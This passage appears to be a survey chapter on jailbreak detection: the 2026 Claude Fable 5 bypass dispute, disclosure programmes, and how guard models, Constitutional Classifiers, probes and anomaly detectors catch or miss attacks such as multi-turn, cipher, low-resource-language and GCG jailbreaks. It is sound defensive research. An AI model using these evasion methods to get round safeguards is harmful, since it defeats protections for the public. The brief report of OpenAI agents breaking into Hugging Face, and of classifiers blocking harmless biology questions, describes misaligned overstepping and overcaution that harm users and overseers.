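Both research teams decided what counted as a new family of attacks before they ran their tests. If they had instead called an attack a variant when the detector caught it and a new family when it didn't, their conclusion would have been true by definition. But attackers can combine old techniques into something that is neither clearly new nor clearly familiar. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple techniques that were already public. A detector can learn to recognise variants, but a company's detector may not have learned the ones attackers use.

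### The Claude Fable 5 case

In June 2026 this lag between attack and defence became a national policy issue. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Before the release, Anthropic, government bodies and outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of the safeguards.

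Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it in a call with White House officials about something else. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening.

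The two sides disagreed about how serious the finding was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described it as a narrow bypass that revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws. The company later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

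The government's side comes mainly from David Sacks, a White House adviser. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to the report's contents, and that defenders need this kind of help from AI.

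Both sides may have been right about different things. The safeguards failed to block something they were supposed to block, which could be a sign of worse failures to come. But the help that got through seems to have given an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but it named the models it tested, so others could repeat the comparison. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes as odd the government's decision to act over capabilities that were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge.

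According to press accounts from the time, summarised by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many security experts replied that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that no technical fix is known. One possible reason, based on the known-pattern argument rather than any impossibility proof, is that testers can try the attacks they know or can invent before a release, but not those that other people will think of later.

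The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead. The company still thought it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant, so the dispute ended with a fix for the known problem, although officials had reportedly demanded complete resistance.

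The 99%, like Peng and colleagues' result for attacks that use the same strategy as the example, is a good result for one known technique but little evidence of how well the classifier will detect the next. The new classifier is probably less narrow than a signature, because Anthropic aimed it at the behaviour that Amazon had reported and not just at particular wording. But the same breadth affects innocent users, and Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

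Anthropic had already made Fable 5's classifiers block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A user who gets slightly past the classifiers may therefore get only harmless help, and Anthropic says this is what happened in Amazon's finding. The margin can make the first successful attacks less useful, although it doesn't help a detector recognise new attacks sooner. It also blocks legitimate requests from defenders.

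### Finding out sooner

How much a late detector matters depends partly on how late it is. Suppose that attackers use a new exploit successfully $r$ times a day, that the developer learns of it after $d$ days, and that blocking it takes another $f$ days. About

$$r\,(d+f)$$

attacks succeed before the block. With invented values of 50 attacks a day, 30 days to discover the exploit and 2 days to block it, the total is 1,600. An instant fix would prevent only 100 of these, while discovering the exploit in half the time would prevent 750. Peng and colleagues' method shortens $f$, and assumes that someone has already found the attack. They also warn that speed may not be enough when a single response could cause great harm, since the first success is then already too many.

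Developers can look for new exploits in their own records. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly to investigate jailbreaks, and says this has hurt it somewhat with customers. Developers can also learn about exploits from outsiders. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, easily got its attention, but most people who find a jailbreak have no such connection.

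Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that people who find jailbreaks often have nowhere safe to report them. Both work for AI safety research organisations, and Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers, so they know the problem first-hand and would also benefit from better terms. According to their August 2026 article, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, if they have such programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that produced detailed help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

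The programmes that do exist have drawbacks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic require researchers to sign agreements not to discuss their findings without permission. Anthropic's agreement applies even after the problem is fixed. It is unclear whether researchers who sign may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. The developers also grade the reports themselves, using unpublished criteria, and have a reason to grade them low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging reports at all, since a written record of a known danger could help someone who later sues them.

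After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other developers, and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like to see similar programmes for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons, and from other companies.

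Google has defended its position by arguing that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results support this claim for filters. Piet and colleagues prefer to update a separate detector because retraining the main model is slower and more expensive.

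A developer that receives many reports also has to decide which are urgent. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could obtain it

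Amazon's finding would presumably get a low score on the first, since weaker models gave the same help. A shared scale might have let the government and Anthropic argue about that score instead of about whether the company was taking the matter seriously. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the partners also want a standard definition of a universal jailbreak. Without one, two companies can make the same claim about their models and mean different things.

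Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected developer at once. The developers would have a limited time to respond before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would publish statistics, including how long each company took to fix a problem. They base the proposal on the CERT Coordination Center in the United States, which has handled reports of software flaws this way since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to that centre, but it depends on developers choosing to take part.

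The comparison with software has a limit. Once a company fixes a software flaw, attackers generally can't use it on updated machines, so publishing the details does less damage. A retrained detector may still miss a variant of an attack, and nobody can force an update on a model that people have already downloaded. Barton-Cooper and Gleave partly account for this by keeping full prompts and harmful responses confidential while letting researchers describe their work in general terms. But other developers need the full prompts to train their own detectors, so the clearinghouse would have to hold a large collection of working jailbreaks and share it with several companies, and attackers would have good reason to steal it.

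## Classifiers that judge meaning: how they are built and deployed

Jailbreaks take many forms, but their aims are easier to predict. Someone who wants help with a chemical weapon needs an answer about chemical weapons, whether they ask through a role-play story or in a cipher. A developer can therefore train a classifier to recognise the forbidden subject instead of the trick used to ask about it.

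The superstitious theatre could also check answers this way. Its customers can allude to *Macbeth* in more ways than any list could hold, but an answer that gives away the ending has to describe it, so a classifier that recognises the plot could block the answer without reading the question. The main difficulty is then separating harmful discussion of a subject from harmless discussion. Most people who mention a dangerous chemical have a good reason, so someone has to specify which questions are allowed, and the classifier has to learn to distinguish them from the rest.

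### Early guard models

Two guard models from Meta illustrate the two approaches, one focused mainly on the subject of a text and the other on the attack technique. Llama Guard, released in December 2023, is a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that Meta trained to classify whether a text is unsafe and to name the category of harm. Prompt Guard, released in July 2024, has only 86 million parameters and detects signs of a jailbreak or a prompt injection.

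Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, compared nine guardrails, some of them in two versions. They attacked the small open model Llama-3-8B in nine ways and recorded how many jailbreak prompts each guardrail let through. These are some of the results for the two Meta models when they read only the prompt:

| Attack | Prompt Guard let through | Llama Guard let through |
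|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that people shared online | 0% | 56% |
| Machine-optimised text | 8% | 39% |
| Prompts that another language model wrote and refined | 94% | 46% |
| Requests in Bengali | 100% | 95% |
| Conversations that adapt over several turns | 100% | 100% |

Prompt Guard did very well on prompts that look like attacks, but it let through every request in Bengali, where the language was the only disguise. Llama Guard's results were less extreme but poor throughout. It judges the subject of a request, which helps only if it can understand the text, and the small version of Llama 2 it is built on probably understood little Bengali.

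A prompt that gets past the guardrail can still fail, because the model behind it may refuse. Without any guardrail, the attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time on average. Llama Guard lowered this only to 22.7% when it checked prompts, and Prompt Guard lowered it to 16.3%. GuardReasoner achieved the lowest rate, 13.5%, but it writes out its reasoning before each verdict, which made it slow and used a lot of memory.

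The adaptive conversations succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the guardrails. The lowest success rate was 64%, against a guardrail that also flagged 8.3% of ordinary instructions. Wang and colleagues found a simple way to reduce false alarms, which is to give the guard model the response as well as the prompt. On a set of harmless but alarming-looking prompts, this cut the flag rate of WildGuard, another guard model, from over 10% to under 5%.

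### From written rules to training examples

Anthropic's researchers took on a narrower task in January 2025. Their Constitutional Classifiers look for detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The name comes from a "constitution", a set of written rules about content, which is a separate document from the one that describes how Claude should behave. Sharma and colleagues built the classifiers in four steps:

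1. They wrote rules about what is permitted and what is forbidden. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without safety training wrote questions in every category, and then both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
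3. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, alone or in combination. A model also wrote new attacks from descriptions of known ones.
4. They added a pool of harmless queries and trained the classifiers on the whole collection.

Sharma and colleagues consider the list of permitted categories essential for limiting needless refusals. A classifier that saw chemistry only in harmful examples could learn to treat all chemistry as a sign of harm.

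If a new danger appears, the researchers can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for an attack. The third step still draws on techniques known from past attacks. The classifiers generally caught more attacks as the researchers added more kinds of transformation, so the classifiers had evidently learned something about attack techniques as well as subjects.

### Cutting off an answer midway

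Two classifiers guard the model. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and is also trained on attempts to agree on a private code with the model. The output classifier gives a new estimate after every token of the response.

Each training example has one label for the complete response, but the output classifier has to judge incomplete ones. Sharma and colleagues therefore train it to predict the final label from every possible beginning of the response. Let $z_t$ be its raw score after token $t$, and let $\sigma$ be the sigmoid function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The prediction after token $t$ is

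$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau).$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. The classifier learns at first from its current score and later from its highest score so far.

In use, the highest token score determines whether the system cuts off a response, because the system can't resume a response once it has stopped it. If the scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, the response ends at the second token, and the low third score makes no difference. But training on the maximum score from the start can be unstable, because it corrects only the highest-scoring token in each example.

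### What the first red-teamers found

To test a prototype, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that they spent 4,720 hours on this, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

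A language model graded each answer against a checklist of the information that a model without safety training typically gives. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half as many points as the answers of the model without safety training. The participants knew how the system was built. For most of the programme, they could also resubmit after learning which of their answers had passed. A real attacker without expertise would not get this feedback.

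None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, but nine contained answers to more than six. Since a universal jailbreak doesn't have to work for every request, those nine would qualify at this level of detail. The researchers concluded that nobody had found one by using a stricter standard, which required answers as detailed as the unrestricted model's. By that standard, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six by combining several reports.

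The looser standard probably exaggerates the danger. Many of the highest-scoring reports scored well because they were long, or because they reworded a question until it was nearly harmless. One report seemed to answer everything because of a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the response.

Sharma and colleagues also use a simple model to explain why partial success may not help an attacker much. They imagine a scientific process with many steps, where the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If ten steps all require a detailed answer and the chances are independent, the attacker's chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. The real chance would be higher, because an attacker can try again or look up a missing step in a library.

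The prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot service, which would make it useless as a product. A system that refuses that much is bound to refuse many attacks too, so the 3,000 hours of testing can't support claims about a more lenient version.

### A usable version

The researchers then built a more lenient system that covered only chemical weapons. They expanded the rules for permitted content, reset the thresholds, and trained the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. This system blocked over 95% of 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from its training data, compared with 14% for safety training alone.

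In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more conversations. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. These figures made the approach look practical, but no human red-teamers had attacked this system.

The narrow subject also helped keep false positives low. When the researchers applied the improved methods to the prototype's broader rules, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. Under the chemical-weapons rules, the system wrongly flagged harmless chemistry questions more often than average, as one would expect from a system that classifies by subject.

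Replaying a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts gives some idea of what each part of the prototype contributed. The safety-trained model alone gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The rate was low even without classifiers because many participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers.

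### Judging the exchange as a whole

An attacker can evade separate classifiers for prompts and responses by arranging a conversation so that neither half looks harmful without the other. In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported that further testing had found two families of such attacks. One scattered the request across a longer text, and the other disguised the answer.

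Such disguises make the model less useful to the attacker, because they force it to work in an awkward way. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, which it normally answered with 74.2% accuracy. Under one attack its accuracy fell to 49%, and under another to 32.3%. An attacker who can't check the answers would struggle to use a model that is wrong half the time. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

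The exchange classifier closes much of this gap. It assesses the prompt first, then checks the response together with the prompt, one batch of tokens at a time, as the model generates it. The existing input classifier did this well, so there was no need to train a new one.

An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Red-teamers found 13 such attacks against the old pair of classifiers, four of which got answers to all eight questions. They found two against the exchange classifier, one of which got answers to all eight. The exchange classifier can therefore still miss a universal jailbreak, though the red-teamer who found this one needed 100 hours.

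### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce the computation the exchange classifier needs, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which a smaller classifier passes the exchanges it flags to a larger one, and only the larger one can block an exchange. A false alarm by the smaller classifier uses some extra computation but doesn't affect the user, so the developer can set that classifier's threshold very low.

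If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the smaller one costs about a third of a unit. About 10% of traffic goes on to the second stage, so the average cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.43.$$

The first stage uses more than three-quarters of this computation, so making that stage more efficient saves the most. The whole system used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, though part of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software.

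In this round, red-teamers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of the five got the model to answer all the questions in detail. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for this two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced that its own automated attack had succeeded against defences of this kind.

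The footnote affects how to interpret the other results. A bounty programme measures what its participants can do with the time and tools they choose to use, and people with more of both can achieve more.

### A probe inside the model

An activation probe makes the first stage almost free. Let $\psi_t$ be the guarded model's activations from every layer at token $t$, $W$ the probe's learned weights and $b$ a constant. The probe calculates

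$$z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t).$$

The result $p_t$ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate language model with only 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 20,000 times as many.

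A probe this simple can react strongly to a single odd token. During training, the researchers therefore average the raw scores over the last $M$ tokens, with $M = 16$:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8. The 8 alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of all 16 scores is −3.25, which gives about 4%, so the response continues. A passage of real instructions would score high on many tokens in a row, which would raise the average. In live use, the system instead keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

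The other change concerns the way the probe learns from its mistakes. Two responses can share a harmless introduction, after which one turns to forbidden instructions and the other doesn't. Ordinary training would push the score for that introduction towards 50%, because it appears once with each label. Cunningham and colleagues instead give each token's error a weight that grows with its score:

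$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

With $\tau$ set to 1, a token with an average score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with −4. The probe therefore receives almost no penalty for rating a response's introduction as harmless, even if the response later becomes harmful. A confident alarm in a harmless response is penalized heavily, which suits a system where a single alarm ends the response.

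The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, only slightly more than with a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model. Both the averaging and the weighting improved the result, and probes that used fewer layers did worse. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the Haiku classifier did. The test replayed old attacks, so nobody was trying to fool the probe.

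The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, probably because the probe uses the model's activations and the classifier uses the text. Combining them stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers. In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. For those exchanges, the system bases its decision on a weighted sum of the two raw scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier.

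### How much the successor improved

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 1 December 2025. The probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges. Red-teamers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it. The results for all four designs are as follows, with the cost of the old pair set at 100:

| System | Cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Flagged in real traffic |
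|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe with second-stage classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in computation. The final system needs about 40 times less than the exchange classifier and almost 30 times less than the old pair. The safeguard used to add a quarter to the computation for every answer, and now adds very little.

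The change in false alarms is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the old design flagged only 0.073%. Most of the difference must therefore come from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds. The exchange classifier and the cascade both flagged less than the final system.

The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries. They would have found about four at the old pair's rate and about two at the cascade's, so the probe's advantage over the cascade could easily be due to chance. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments between rounds. No one found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in the final round, but no one did in the cascade's bounty programme either, and experts still broke the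 cascade.

### Classifiers in service in late 2026

Anthropic still sells one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos, and Mythos has looser safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

When Fable's classifiers flag a request, they can pass it to a less capable model. Anthropic calls this a fallback. It is gentler than a refusal, but at first it was very common. Mowshowitz's review of the June release, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that triggered fallbacks "sometimes comically" broad. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update reduced these fallbacks by about 85%. Users should now have far less trouble with everyday questions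 about symptoms, lab results or school biology.

An 85% cut means that the company was willing to answer most of the biology requests it had been blocking. A count of fallbacks doesn't show whether the looser classifiers also miss more attacks.

Anthropic remained more cautious about cybersecurity. In its September system card for Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model had become better at hacking. The classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they still triggered more readily than those for Opus 5, another Anthropic model. The company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which does not rule out less serious ones.

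Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, comparing their test scores shows how much the safeguards lower performance. The software blogger paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of programming and other command-line work. Anthropic attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards in a footnote, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. For a programmer, this gap is a more useful measure than the share of all traffic that a classifier flags.

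Passing a request to a less capable fallback model limits the harm if an attack works, but that model may be easier to attack. paddo reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack was against the fallback model.

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but with a different first stage. Cunningham and colleagues describe its 2025 systems, in which a fast classifier determines only whether a conversation is about biology, and a slower one examines those that are. Recognizing the topic is simpler than recognizing a jailbreak attempt, and an attacker has to hide the whole topic to avoid the second stage. The drawback is that harmless conversations about biology, such as students' homework questions, also go through the slower check. Google's researchers have developed activation probes for Gemini, so all three companies have worked on ways to screen large amounts of traffic with little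 compute.

For Astra, OpenAI added monitoring that can stop possibly unauthorised activity. OpenAI also says, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its products at the time would have stopped its own agents from breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. If so, those agents were working without the protection that covered ordinary customers, and a classifier cannot stop activity it does not check.

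OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The warning is about tests of the model's own behaviour, but it applies equally to a classifier that a group of red-teamers has failed to break.

### Experts and uncovered subjects

A classifier can have a low flag rate across all traffic and still flag a large share of messages from people who work on a sensitive subject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that virologists write 1,000 of every million messages, and that a classifier blocks 330 of theirs and 170 of everyone else's. The overall rate is 0.05%, as in the tests on Sonnet 4.5, but the classifier blocks about a third of the virologists' messages.

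Better training can reduce accidental blocks, such as when a classifier blocks a question about a blood test, but many of the blocks that experts run into are deliberate. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that even after the August update, Fable 5 still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. As with the question about painkiller doses, reading the text more accurately can't show who is asking.

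Both companies have therefore begun verifying their customers. Anthropic has verification programmes for biomedical and cybersecurity organisations, and OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a group of testers and then through a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue. Such checks probably work better for a university hospital than for a freelance researcher or a student, who may have no institution to vouch for them. They also give attackers a reason to steal a verified customer's account.

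The classifiers also cover only a few subjects. Constitutional Classifiers began with weapons of mass destruction, and Anthropic's later safeguards added cybersecurity. For most other kinds of harm, the main protection is still the model's own tendency to refuse. Each new subject needs its own rules and adds false alarms. If the rules for twenty subjects each wrongly flagged a different 0.05% of traffic, together they would wrongly flag 1%.

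A classifier can't recognize some harms by their subject. Few people discuss purifying nerve agents in ordinary conversation, so the topic alone is a strong signal. Fraud lacks such a signal, because a convincing fake letter from a bank has the same subject, tone and wording as a real one.

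## Methods for detecting attacks never seen before

Anomaly detection starts from ordinary prompts, which a developer can collect without having examples of a new attack or knowing what subject it will be about. The developer models these prompts, scores each new prompt by how far it departs from the model, and flags it if the score passes a threshold. To aim for a false positive rate of 1%, the developer sets the threshold so that 1% of a sample of harmless prompts score above it. Since the method doesn't rely on examples of attacks, it could in principle work as well on new jailbreaks as on known ones.

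Detecting new attacks by how unusual they look is difficult because most unusual prompts are harmless. People paste in crossword grids, error logs, Old Norse poems and random keystrokes. A detector that blocks the strangest 1% of a million prompts will block 10,000 of them, even if none is an attack. Attackers also have good reason to make their prompts look ordinary, and a jailbreak written as a polite request for help with a training course may be much less strange than an error log. Researchers have therefore looked for a measure that separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts, including the odd ones.

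### Perplexity and gibberish

One of the first measures they tried was perplexity, which expresses how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text $X$ of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(X) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

If the model gave every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50, as if the model had been choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at each step. Machine-optimised jailbreaks have higher perplexity than fluent text because the programs that search for them don't require the result to form a sentence.

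In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested perplexity filters on five small models against GCG, a program that searches for jailbreak prompts. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. At most 1% of the GCG prompts passed the filter. When GCG also optimized for low perplexity, its attacks became much less effective.

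But the filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average, or 8.9% when it checked the text ten tokens at a time. Jain and colleagues considered this rate too high for a filter that rejects everything it flags. Because of how they chose the threshold, the filter also passed every harmful request in AdvBench that came without an exploit.

Perplexity measures form, and form is a poor guide to meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives these values from GPT-2, an old language model:

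| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

Reversing the meaning less than doubles the perplexity score, while a typing error that leaves the meaning unchanged multiplies it by more than seven. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that code, web addresses and mathematics also tend to score high. In its tests on prompt injection, a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced gibberish and poorly against one that produced readable text. The filter takes little extra computation, since a model calculates the probabilities anyway, but an attacker can avoid it by writing proper sentences.

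### Attacks that break easily

A readable jailbreak may depend on its exact wording, so deleting a single word may make the model refuse. If someone deletes a word from a question about baking bread, the model will probably still answer it. *JAILGUARD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to detect attacks. It creates up to eight altered copies of an input, collects the model's response to each, and flags the input if the responses differ too much. Like active monitoring, it tests how the model responds to a prompt and has to run the model several extra times.

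JailGuard classified 86.14% of text inputs correctly, in a collection that covered jailbreaks and prompt injection. Its accuracy on harmless inputs was above 80%, so it could have flagged nearly one in five of them. The researchers chose its settings using the same 15 types of attack, across text and images, on which they tested it, and they warn that it may do less well on others. Fragility may be common among attacks, but the researchers had to learn from known attacks how to alter the text and how large a difference to treat as suspicious.

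### Following a prompt through the layers

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (June 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues proposed a detector that uses the model's activations. They reason that a jailbreak's payload and exploit affect the model differently, so its activations should resemble those of openly malicious requests in some layers and those of harmless prompts in others, mostly later ones. A harmless prompt's activations should resemble those of other harmless prompts in every layer.

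Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, or MTK, checks this as follows:

1. The developer collects a reference bank of 800 harmless prompts and 800 openly malicious requests, none of them jailbreaks.
2. For a new prompt, MTK takes the activations at the last token in each layer. It sorts the bank in that layer from the nearest prompt to the farthest.
3. It records how far down the list the nearest harmless prompt comes. This is the rank $r_\ell$ for layer $\ell$. (In practice MTK averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts, so that one stray neighbour matters less.)
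4. The ranks from all $L$ layers form a trajectory $(r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_L)$, which MTK compares with the trajectories of harmless prompts.

In its last step, MTK uses an isolation forest, which splits the data at random until each item is on its own. Unusual items take fewer splits to separate.

In a simple example, the bank holds five harmless and five malicious prompts, and the model has four layers. A question about bread might have the ranks 1, 1, 1, 1, because a harmless prompt is nearest in every layer. A jailbreak might have the ranks 4, 6, 3, 1. In the second layer, all five malicious prompts are closer to it than any harmless one, but by the last layer a harmless prompt is nearest, and the model answers. A detector that checked only the last layer would miss the jailbreak.

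Zhang and colleagues tested MTK with ten kinds of jailbreak on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its average score was 0.94, where 0.5 is chance, and it beat seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of jailbreak and model. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, MTK flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a request for a bomb-shaped cake recipe. Another detector, which uses a second language model, flagged 55% of these prompts, although it caught slightly more attacks. MTK had an advantage on this test because 200 of the harmless prompts in its bank came from the same collection as the alarming-sounding test prompts.

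The results get much worse as the permitted false positive rate falls. For GCG attacks they were:

| False positive rate | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 5% | 93% |
| 2.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 19% |

A service that allows as few false alarms as Anthropic's would have to run MTK at a setting near the bottom of this table, where it misses four out of five attacks. The other two detectors in the comparison did worse.

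The attacks in these tests were only partly unseen. MTK had no examples of jailbreaks, so the exploits were new to it, but some of the malicious requests in its bank came from AdvBench, as did all the requests inside the test jailbreaks. This overlap probably didn't matter much, because in a separate comparison MTK scored about the same on average whether its malicious requests came from AdvBench or from an unrelated collection.

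### Neither harmless nor openly harmful

Derya and Sunar use fewer measurements in *Revisiting JBShield* (May 2026). JBShield is an earlier detector that looks for two patterns in a model's activations, one typical of harmful content and the other of a particular type of jailbreak. It needs about 30 examples of each type of jailbreak and works only if the type is known. Derya and Sunar's replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), needs no examples of jailbreaks.

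RTV relies on an earlier finding that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds largely to one direction in its activations. In each layer, the developer estimates this direction from the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. RTV then measures how closely a new prompt's activations align with the direction at the last five tokens in each of three layers. The result is a fingerprint $f$ of 15 numbers between −1 and 1.

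Harmless prompts form one cluster of fingerprints and openly harmful prompts another. If a cluster has the average $\mu$ and the spread $\Sigma$ (a table of how much the 15 numbers vary and how they vary together), the distance of the new prompt from it is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}.$$

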